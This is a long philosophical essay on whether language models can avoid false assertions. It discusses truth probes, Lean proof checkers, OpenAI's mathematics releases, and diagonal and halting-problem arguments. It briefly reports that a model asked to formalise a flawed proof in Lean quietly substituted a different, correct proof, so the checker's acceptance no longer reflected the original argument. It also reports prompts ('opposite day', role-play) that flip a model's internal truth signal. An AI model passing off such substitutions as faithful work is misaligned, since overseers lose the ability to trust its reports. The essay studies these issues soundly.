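Line 4 depends on what counts as representing a proposition. Mácha requires a separate unit that is true or false (or has a probability), can combine with other units, and is tied to something checkable. Engineers must also be able to find the unit and change it on its own. He describes an experiment in which De Cao and colleagues (2021) corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. Changing the answer to "Windhoek" also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

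So the model had no separate place for the fact about Namibia, but it may still have represented that fact. Suppose a clerk keeps a card index of capitals and smudges the next card whenever she corrects one. Her index is bad, but it does record capitals. Mácha accepts that current models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors (lists of numbers). His objection is that this format doesn't keep propositions separate.

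### Grounded words and false sentences

Some philosophers ask how a model's words refer to things before they ask about propositions. A model learns the word "Windhoek" from other words, so it is unclear what connects the word to the city. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this the vector grounding problem. In the passage that Mácha quotes, they answer in part that training can give a model's internal states functions that involve the world. Fine-tuning a model to suit people's preferences selects states that make accurate outputs more likely. They think pretraining alone can sometimes have this effect too.

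This resembles the account on which a stuck fuel gauge is wrong because its function is still to indicate petrol. If training selected a state because it helped the model to name capitals correctly, that state may have the function of carrying information about capitals, and it misrepresents them when it fails. Some hallucinations would then be misrepresentations, not signs that the model represents nothing. But, as with the frog and the fly, it is hard to say exactly what the function is. Raters can reward only answers they believe, so if they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward "Sydney", and the states selected in training might have the function of tracking the raters' opinions.

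Mácha objects that grounding every word wouldn't prevent hallucination. A model could take "Moscow", "capital" and "Namibia", all properly connected to the world, and produce "Moscow is the capital of Namibia". He is right, because meaningful words can be combined into a false statement, as Plato's visitor showed by saying that Theaetetus flies. But this doesn't count against grounding as an account of meaning, because an account of meaning has to allow for false sentences.

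### A vector for each proposition

Mácha proposes giving each atomic proposition its own vector in the model's basic layer. He takes the idea of atomic propositions from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, where they are independent, meaning that the truth of one never settles whether another is true. Ideally the vectors would be at right angles, so that engineers could change the model's position along one without changing its position along the others. Mácha calls this a research programme and doesn't claim to have shown that anyone could build it.

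One difficulty is that a space with d dimensions has at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another. For a town with 100 shops, there are 100 × 168 = 16,800 propositions about which shop is open at which hour of the week, too many for each to have its own such direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Mácha admits that atomic propositions would far outnumber the 50,000 or so tokens that models handle now.

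Independence is also hard to find. "The pharmacy shuts at noon on Saturdays" and "The pharmacy shuts at six on Saturdays" can't both be true, so they aren't independent. Wittgenstein had a similar difficulty with propositions about degrees of a quality and eventually gave up on atomic propositions. Mácha treats independence as an ideal for engineers to approximate and would leave conflicts like this one to a higher level of the model.

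Such a model would represent false propositions as well as true ones, because a vector for "The pharmacy is open" is useful only if the model can mark the proposition as true or as false. There are 2ⁿ ways to mark n independent propositions, and only one marks them all correctly. For Ann and Bob's office, n is 2, so three of the four ways contain a mistake.

So the remedy for hallucination would give us a model that fits Eco's principle perfectly. Mácha seems to accept this. He says that solving the representation problem would produce models of language that could express all possible facts, but that we would also have to solve the source problem to get models of the world. If the pharmacy changed its hours last week, a model with a perfectly separate vector for the old hours would still give Nora those hours, and she would make a wasted trip.

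### What it would take for a model to believe something

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about finding propositions in current models. He wants to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. This requires knowing which proposition a system represents as well as which concepts are active in it, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether it represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition. For example, a model might represent *the pharmacy is open* because it takes the pharmacy to be open, or only because Nora has asked what Tom should do if it is.

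Chalmers uses a notion of attitude broad enough to cover even thermostats, so he can avoid arguing about whether models have minds. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims to bring it to 70. He says that on most theories, what a state represents depends on the information it carries and how the system uses it.

One of his examples has both. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello, and found that they could tell from its internal activity whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the activity from the pattern for a black piece to the pattern for a white one, the network's moves became more appropriate to a board with a white piece there. The actual board had not changed, so it seems natural to say that the network now misrepresented it, much as the bacteria misrepresented the direction of safe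 water when someone held a magnet above them.

The evidence is less clear for facts about the wider world. Chalmers describes how researchers edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like the consequence of a belief. But when they gave it "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the researchers haven't found a robust representation of the proposition with this method, but he hopes for better methods. Mácha thinks editing failures show that the middle layers of a model are the wrong place for propositions.

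They also disagree about how much error is compatible with having beliefs. Mácha argues that models hallucinate too pervasively for us to interpret them under Davidson's principle of charity, which says that we can interpret a speaker only if we take most of his beliefs to be true. Chalmers had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that humans give many wrong answers too. He thinks that giving the same wrong answer every time suggests a false belief, while a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question may be more like a person who half believes something.

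Mácha replies that people make mistakes against a background of beliefs they can justify, whereas a model produces all its output, right and wrong, by the same statistical mechanism. The point about mechanism isn't very convincing, since people presumably use the same brain for right and wrong answers. Models also aren't wrong about everything. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 99 per cent of the paper's general yes/no questions correctly. These were basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but Davidson's background of agreement consists largely of basic truths.

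### Looking for truth with a probe

Researchers have also looked for truth inside models more directly, with small programs called probes. They run a statement through the model and record the vector h that one of its layers produces at the last token. A simple probe turns h into a probability that the statement is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is another vector and b is a number. The researchers adjust both until P(true) is near 1 for statements they labelled true and near 0 for those they labelled false. If the probe then works on new statements, they call the direction of w a "truth direction", because true statements tend to lie further along it. The probe doesn't receive the words, so it can succeed only if h contains information about whether the statement is true.

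Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained slightly more complicated probes on about 6,000 statements from six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They tested each probe on a topic it hadn't been trained on, with fairly good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30b, and their probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts and falsehoods correctly. They then tried negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than chance.

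A probe that detected truth would give a sentence and its negation opposite labels. A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would be right about a negation only when it was wrong about the original, so it would score about 18 per cent on negations. These probes fell between the two. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the unnegated facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, but this raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

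Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler tried to overcome such failures in *Truth is Universal* (2024), and reported 94 per cent accuracy on simple true and false statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues suggested that the failures came from weaker models rather than from the probes. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations. They measured the chance that a probe would score a random true statement above a random false one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The probes failed on all six topics with both versions of Llama-2-7B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

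"Succeeded" here means only that the measure was above 0.5, so the result supports the claim that more capable models separate truth from falsehood more consistently, but not that they do it perfectly. Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

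They then used a probe to filter answers to trivia questions from the trained Llama-3.1-8B, of which about 55 per cent were right. The probe classified 80 per cent of the answers as true, and 64 per cent of those really were. For every thousand answers, this works out as:

| | Probe classified as true | Probe classified as false |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 514 | 39 |
| Wrong answers | 288 | 159 |

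The filter would remove about a third of the wrong answers, but more than a third of the answers it let through would still be wrong.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning during a conversation. They found one in Gemma using questions with true and false answers, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, false answers lay further along the "factual" direction than true ones. Perhaps this direction had always represented the expected answer rather than the true one, and the two are usually the same.

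They therefore trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to find something that stayed with the true answers. They summed up its results with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, and the sum is over all questions q. The margin is positive if true answers score higher overall and negative if false ones do.

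Then they replayed conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one of these, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. Gemma's accuracy on questions related to the chakras conversation also fell from 78 per cent to zero, while on general questions it was still 95 per cent. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin went back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a small set of conversations, and they think the model was playing a role and hadn't changed its beliefs.

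If they are right, the direction may represent something like *true according to the character who is speaking*. This would help a model predict text, because authors write dialogue for characters who are wrong. But an engineer who relied on it to detect falsehoods would be misled in exactly the conversations where the model had gone wrong.

Even a probe that worked in every conversation wouldn't show that the model uses what the probe detects, because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Chalmers therefore thinks that researchers should combine probes with interventions, as in the Othello experiment. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

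A probe also can't easily separate what is true from what most people believe. Bao and colleagues say that their probes probably detect an overlap between the two, because models learn from human writing. If most people are right about every statement in the training set, a direction for truth and a direction for common opinion will fit the labels equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would need statements on which popular opinion is wrong, such as the myth that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains.

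Even with these limits, Mácha's line 4 seems too strong, at least in its plain form. In ordinary contexts, capable models carry information that distinguishes many simple truths from falsehoods, and the Othello network used its information about the board. This information does not amount to the separate, independent units that Mácha requires, but people may not have those either.

### Whether a model has to care

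In "ChatGPT is Bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that programs like ChatGPT aim to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, and are indifferent to whether it is true. They called this "soft bullshit", and reserved "hard bullshit" for cases where the speaker also tries to mislead people about their aims. They were confident only that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.

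Chalmers considers the objection that truth doesn't matter to models at all. He replies that fine-tuning usually rewards true answers, and that even predicting the next word as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs about the world. Mácha objects that the most probable words aren't always the true ones. The myth about the brain, for example, appears in text much more often than the correction. Mácha is right about this, but Chalmers needs only that the most probable words are usually true.

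Levinstein and Herrmann similarly expect that systems will often track the truth to achieve other goals. A student who cares only about passing a chemistry exam still has a reason to learn which answers are correct. Gemma got 99 per cent of the general questions right because people who knew the facts wrote them down and engineers trained the model on what they wrote. Mácha says that a model's statement may be true by coincidence, and no doubt some are, but coincidence can't explain a score that high.

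We can't infer how often a speaker will be wrong from whether it cares about truth. A good fuel gauge is accurate without caring about truth. Gulliver's master, in Swift's novel, cared about truth a great deal and still wrongly thought there could be no country beyond the sea.

If a chatbot tells Nora that the pharmacy is open when it is shut, she has the same problem whether or not the chatbot cares about the truth. Jumbly Grindrod argued in "Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality" (2024) that a model's words can have meaning because they belong to an existing language, even if the model has no thoughts for them to express. Suppose engineers examine the model with a perfect probe. They might find that it represented the pharmacy as open, that it represented the pharmacy as shut but printed the opposite, or that it represented nothing about the pharmacy. They would need to know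 which before they could repair the model, but the sentence Nora read was false in all three cases.

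## Systems that can state falsehoods but assert only truths

Engineers who can't repair a model may still be able to stop its false sentences from reaching Nora. Even a dull system that could state falsehoods but never asserted any would refute the step from "can" to "will" in the argument from signs.

### A database and a calculator

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe such a system, which consists of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. If a question is in the database, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, the system gives the stored answer. If someone types a well-formed calculation, such as 3 + 8, it gives the result. It responds to everything else with "I don't know".

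The system can state falsehoods in the sense Eco's principle requires. Its calculator can display 12 as easily as 11. If the database also has an entry for silver, the system can print "Ag", which would be false as an answer about gold. But it gives each question one answer with probability 1. If the stored answers are right and the calculator works, the system's error rate is exactly 0.

This system fits the formal definition of a language model, which is any assignment of probabilities to texts, even though nobody trained it. More importantly, the argument from signs has no premise about training, so anyone who excludes the system for being untrained is making a different argument, about learning.

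Even a system this small needs some care. An eight-digit pocket calculator gives 1 ÷ 3 as 0.3333333, which is false if we read it as exact, so the makers would have to restrict it to whole numbers or add "approximately". They would also have to update any entry for the pharmacy's opening hours whenever the hours changed.

### Statements that nobody can prove

The database contains only what people put into it. Proof assistants, programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs, can establish truths that nobody has stored. One of them is Lean, a programming language that the Microsoft researcher Leonardo de Moura invented more than a decade ago (Metz, *Cyber Defence*). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of a proof.

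Anyone can write "2 + 2 = 5" in Lean. What nobody can do, if Lean works as it should, is supply a proof that the kernel accepts. Lean builds whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that adds one, so 2 is S(S(0)). It has two rules for addition:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

These rules give:

2 + 2 = 2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

A proof of "2 + 2 = 4" can simply tell the kernel to work out the left side and compare it with the right. The same proof fails for "2 + 2 = 5". But there are infinitely many other proofs someone could try, so we need a general reason to think none of them would work. It is roughly this:

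1. The axioms are true.
2. Each rule of inference leads only from truths to truths.
3. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a rule.
4. So every statement with an accepted proof is true.

If we count Lean as asserting a statement when its kernel accepts a proof of it, then Lean asserts only truths, although its language also contains many false sentences. A failed proof doesn't count as an assertion that the statement is false, because Lean also rejects flawed proofs of true theorems.

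(Lean lets people write "sorry" where a proof should go, so that they can leave gaps and fill them later. It gives a warning when they do this, and anyone who wants only truths has to treat such a statement as unproved.)

### Checking what a model produces

Because of softmax, a chatbot can produce any falsehood that its tokens can spell. If the model's scores for the n possible next tokens are z₁ to zₙ, softmax gives token i the probability:

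P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

No power of e (about 2.718) is 0, so no token has a probability of 0. Suppose there are only three candidates after "The pharmacy is", with scores of 8 for "open", 3 for "shut" and −4 for "purple". Their probabilities are about 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.000006. If the pharmacy is open and a thousand people ask about it, the model will almost certainly output "shut" at least once.

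This holds only if the system samples from all the tokens. Engineers can set a token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability 0, or keep only the few most probable tokens at each step. But these rules act on single tokens, and only what a whole sentence expresses can be true or false. Banning the word "shut" would block the sentence "The pharmacy is shut" even on a Saturday afternoon when it is true.

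It is easier to let the model finish and then check the result. Suppose a generator produces a text x with probability p̂(x), and a checker accepts or rejects it. The system releases accepted texts and otherwise prints "I don't know". If A is the set of texts the checker accepts, the system's probabilities, q, are:

q(x) = p̂(x) for every x in A

q("I don't know") = 1 − p̂(A)

A sound checker accepts nothing false, so no member of A is in the set of errors, E. Therefore q(E) = 0, even though p̂(E) is greater than 0. This holds however unreliable the generator is, because its quality affects only how often the system asserts anything. A generator that finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one in 1,000 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 5,000.

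Repeated attempts are much riskier with an unsound checker. Suppose the checker accepts one in 10,000 bad arguments for a false claim. After 10,000 attempts, there is a 63 per cent chance that it has accepted at least one. The probe that Bao and colleagues used to filter trivia answers accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones, so it would soon accept a wrong answer from a model that kept trying.

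Several companies now pair generators with Lean. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs* describes a model from the French company Mistral that writes Lean proofs. By Mistral's count, it solved 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for students. It failed to produce an acceptable proof for the other 85, so it left them unanswered rather than asserting a false theorem.

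### Manuscripts with and without proofs in Lean

OpenAI has published mathematics both with and without this kind of check. In August 2026 it released ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results.

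Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

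Each manuscript presents a theorem as the answer to a problem, and by the test we used for chatbots, a false theorem presented this way is an error. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results might be wrong, so perhaps it never asserted them. But the warning covers the whole collection, and readers can't tell from it which theorems to doubt.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If OpenAI had also held back the rest until they had Lean proofs, its release rule would have been very similar to the one above.

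A check also has to come before the assertion. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until its members are convinced it is correct. Their review may keep a faulty proof out of circulation, but it can't prevent a false assertion of the conclusion, because OpenAI has already announced it.

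### How errors can return

A proof checker guarantees that the system asserts only truths if the axioms are also true. Lean has three standard axioms beyond its basic rules, and users can add their own. If someone adds "2 + 2 = 5", the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it. Every other statement also becomes provable, because the new axiom contradicts ordinary arithmetic and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, but a person still has to read the list.

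The checker can also have bugs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The newspaper adds that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages, and two versions would probably not share a bug. A false theorem is therefore very unlikely to pass, but ruling that out completely requires assuming that the software and hardware work.

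Like Leibniz's calculus, Lean depends on people for facts about the world, and a proof that starts from the wrong closing time can reach a false conclusion. Verified software has a related problem. As Metz explains, before engineers can prove that a program does what it should, someone has to write down exactly what that is, and they may fail to anticipate how people will use the program.

Finally, the English sentence may differ in meaning from the formal one. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at 0, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. A chatbot that copied this into an answer for a schoolchild would tell her something false, although the kernel had made no mistake.

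Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, study a subtler version of this gap, in which the theorem is correct but the English proof is not. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. The chatbot instead returned a correct proof using the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but this did not show that the English argument was valid.

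The same thing can easily happen when a model keeps revising its "translation" until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether it follows the original reasoning. If the original proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the motion of fluids. For example, the paper claims a bound on one function's derivatives up to order m, given bounds on another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The nearest theorem in the code makes a stronger assumption, with bounds up to order m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues say only that the code doesn't check what the paper claims, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code does contain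 a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

A cautious system could print only the formal statement, or turn it into English by fixed rules that people had checked. "3 − 5 = 0" might come out as "three minus five is zero, if we count every negative result as zero". These rules wouldn't work for everything mathematicians write. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving all the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. But a system that only has to avoid error can use only the sentences its rules cover and decline the rest.

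### A model that only quotes

Kalai and colleagues mention another model that makes no errors, one that only repeats texts from an error-free collection. Real collections contain many errors, but a model could repeat their texts without asserting their contents if it always named the source, in the form "source S says p".

Suppose Nora asks whether the pharmacy is open, and the system answers that the pharmacy's website says "Open until six on Saturdays". If those words are on the website, the answer is true, even if the pharmacy now shuts at noon. The system can check this by searching the page for the words, which is much easier than checking the pharmacy. Its answer is also more useful than Tom's "I am thinking that the pharmacy is open", because pharmacies usually keep their websites up to date, so it gives Nora some evidence about when the pharmacy is open.

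Quotations can also be wrong, though. New York University Press withdrew a history of intelligent design by C. W. Howell because it contained a false quotation, according to Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent*. Howell had misread a passage in a court ruling as the words of Michael Behe, a scholar discussed in the book. A program that searched the ruling for the passage would not have caught the mistake, because the passage was there but the words were not Behe's.

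A quote-only system should claim only that a particular document contained particular words when the system copied it. If it claimed that the document "says" something, it could be wrong. For example, a page with the sentence "It is not true that the pharmacy is open on Sundays" contains the words "the pharmacy is open on Sundays", but it doesn't say that the pharmacy is open then. If the system reports the words and their source correctly, it asserts nothing false, although Nora may still wrongly conclude that the pharmacy is open and go there.

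### Truths that a sound system must leave out

A quote-only system can't tell anyone what its documents omit, and a system that relies on proofs has a gap too. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. It applies to any theory that meets three conditions:

- The theory is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
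- A computer program could list its axioms.
- It contains a modest amount of arithmetic, including addition and multiplication.

Every such theory leaves at least one arithmetical sentence undecided. It proves neither that sentence nor its negation.

Gödel assigned numbers to sentences and proofs, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He could then construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when the theory has no proof of G. If the theory is also sound, the rest is short:

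1. If the theory proved G, G would be false.
2. A sound theory proves nothing false, so it doesn't prove G.
3. So G is true.
4. So the negation of G is false, and the theory doesn't prove that either.

We can add G to the axioms, but the new theory meets the same three conditions and so has an undecided sentence of its own. If we add the negation of G instead, the new theory is consistent, because the old one couldn't prove G, but it has a false axiom. So showing that a system never contradicts itself doesn't show that it asserts only truths.

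A more natural example than G concerns sequences of whole numbers. One such sequence starts with 4, written in powers of 2 as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3, including the exponent, gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. Writing 26 in powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next numbers are 60 and 83, and they keep growing for an enormously long time. Yet Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence built this way eventually reaches 0, whatever number it starts from. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can't prove this. A system that accepted only proofs from those axioms would have to answer "I don't know", while one that also accepted proofs from set theory could answer correctly.

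The Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved a related theorem about truth in the 1930s. Suppose arithmetic had a formula T that held of the numbers of all true arithmetical sentences and no others. By Gödel's method, we could construct a sentence L that is true exactly when T doesn't hold of L's number, and so exactly when L isn't true. This is a contradiction, so there is no such formula. We can define arithmetical truth in a richer language, but we can't define truth for all of that language's sentences within it. Tarski's theorem limits how a language can describe its own truths, but a speaker can assert that 2 + 2 = 4 without having a word for truth.

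Neither theorem forces a system to assert a falsehood. When someone asks about G, the system can say "I don't know" and remain sound. Gödel's theorem would guarantee an error only if the system had to answer every arithmetical question with yes or no. If a program always answered and was always right, we could use the sentences it called true as the axioms of a complete and sound theory, and Gödel proved that no such theory exists.

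## Proofs from computability that every model must err

Suppose Nora asks Tom, "Will your answer to this question be no?", and he has to reply with one word, yes or no.

- If he says yes, he is telling her that his answer will be no. But his answer is yes, so he is wrong.
- If he says no, he is telling her that his answer won't be no. But it is no, so he is wrong again.

More knowledge wouldn't help Tom. Even Olga, who knows everything, would have to say something false if she had to answer yes or no in his place. The question still has a true answer, which anyone except Tom can give. If he says yes, for example, Nora can truthfully say that his answer wasn't no. Tom can't give the true answer himself, because whichever word he chooses makes the other one correct.

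Tom can avoid saying anything false by keeping quiet. He can also give a longer, true reply, such as "I can't answer that truthfully with yes or no". So the question forces an error only from speakers who must answer yes or no. Several proofs that language models must err use a question like Nora's, and it matters whether they allow the model to stay silent or give a longer reply.

### A world built to defeat the models

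Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, avoid the problem of defining truth in the real world by working in what they call a formal world. They list every finite string of characters as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A ground-truth function f gives each string s its only correct output, f(s). The formal world of f is the set of all pairs (s, f(s)).

They treat a language model as a function too, and ignore how it works inside. Both the model and f must be computable, meaning that a program could find the output for any input in a finite time. The model learns from examples of inputs with their correct outputs. If h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the model h after i examples, their definition is:

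h hallucinates with respect to f if, for every i, there is some s such that h⁽ⁱ⁾(s) ≠ f(s)

To avoid hallucinating, a model must match f on every string at some stage of its training. Under this definition, a hallucination can be implausible or even true. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer to whether a shark is a fish or a mammal is "Fish." A model that answered "A shark is a fish" would be hallucinating, because its answer is a different string.

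Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Here is a version with three models and three inputs:

| | Is Ann in? | Is Bob in? | Is the pharmacy open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | **yes** |
| f (correct output) | no | yes | no |

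We get f by going down the diagonal and changing each answer. Model 0 outputs "yes" when asked whether Ann is in, so we make "no" the correct output for that question. Model 0's outputs for the other two questions are correct, but every model now gives at least one wrong output.

For the general proof, Xu and colleagues put all the models on one list, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training. If ĥᵢ is entry number i, they define:

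f(sᵢ) = Δ(ĥᵢ(sᵢ))

Here Δ is any computable rule that changes a string into a different one. Every entry i is therefore wrong about sᵢ. The function f is computable because a program can find f(sᵢ) by running entry i on sᵢ and applying Δ to the result.

They then strengthen this by making f(sᵢ) differ from the outputs of entries 0 through i, so that each entry is wrong about infinitely many inputs. In the table, the correct output for "Is Bob in?" would then have to differ from both Model 0's "yes" and Model 1's "no", such as "purple".

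This construction works only if a program can list the models. Xu and colleagues point out that a program can list all models that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They say this includes every existing large language model, so there is a single f that all of them get wrong. But no program can list all computable models. For these, the theorem shows that each model, taken separately, gets some f wrong.

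It doesn't follow that one computable f defeats every possible model. Since f is computable, some program outside the list we used to construct f gives the correct output for every input in f's world, and that program counts as a language model on their definition.

### From the formal world to Nora's questions

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because the formal world is part of it. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

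- Each input has exactly one correct output.
- The model has to give an output for every input.
- We may choose f after seeing what the models do.
- The model learns only from pairs of inputs and outputs.

Bowen Xu, who is not one of the theorem's three authors, objects to the first assumption because people can express the same answer in many sentences. This problem is easy to fix. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give each input a set of acceptable outputs instead. They prove that there is one such standard by which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. This standard can't be computable in the way f was, because a program that found an acceptable output for every input would be a model that never erred.

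The second assumption matters more. The system with a calculator and a database responds "I don't know" to most questions and asserts nothing false, yet on the formal definition it hallucinates in any world where one of those questions has a different correct output. Xu and colleagues are less strict when they discuss their result. They allow a model to decline any number of questions, and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world.

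That is true, but the formal world may be nothing like ours. When the calculator gives 11 for 3 + 8, it is hallucinating in a formal world where the only correct output is 12, but in that world "3 + 8" doesn't mean the sum of 3 and 8. Putnam showed that we can make almost any consistent text true if we choose its interpretation afterwards, and we can similarly make any answer wrong if we choose the correct outputs afterwards. In the table, "no" is the correct answer about Ann only because Model 0's output was "yes", whereas in a real office the correct answer depends on whether Ann is there.

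A few real questions do have answers that depend on the model, as the answer to Nora's question depended on Tom. We could ask a model, "Which string comes next on the list after the one you are about to output?" Any string it outputs will be wrong. The theorem therefore shows that no real model can give the required output for every well-defined question, or in our terms, that no model is complete. It doesn't show that no model is sound, because a model could truthfully reply that it can't answer this question in the required form.

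The fourth assumption excludes many current chatbots. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem for all computable models doesn't apply if a model gets information about f in other ways, for example from a search engine, a database or rules that people have programmed.

They also draw a more practical conclusion from limits on time. A user might ask for every string of n letters that uses only *a* and *b*. The list has 8 strings when n is 3 and more than a quadrillion when n is 50, so no polynomial-time model can print all of it as n grows. This limits what a model can output, but a model that says the list is too long to print has made no error.

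Bowen Xu adds that a real model's inputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and a large enough table could contain all the answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and questions of exactly 100 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries. Such a table is too large to build, but the diagonal argument doesn't rule it out.

### What a system can cover if it may decline

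Another argument starts from the halting problem. Some computer programs finish, and others, such as one that searches for an odd number divisible by 2, run for ever. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will finish. If such a program existed, we could write a second program that ran the first on the second's own text and then did the opposite of what the first predicted.

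Banerjee and colleagues applied this to language models in 2024. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* reports their argument that models can't detect all their own hallucinations, because doing so would require solving the halting problem, and that models must therefore hallucinate. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that can't recognise every falsehood can still avoid asserting any by asserting only what it has verified. Turing's theorem guarantees an error only if a model has to answer yes or no whenever someone asks whether a program will stop.

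Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, assumes that result and asks what happens when a system can also abstain. He counts only an incorrect yes or no as a hallucination. A system could then avoid hallucinating by always abstaining, so the interesting question is how much it can answer without hallucinating.

His result depends on pairs of sets that no program can separate. Suppose A and B have no members in common. A third set separates them if it contains everything in A and nothing in B. The pair is *computably inseparable* if no program can decide membership in any set that separates them.

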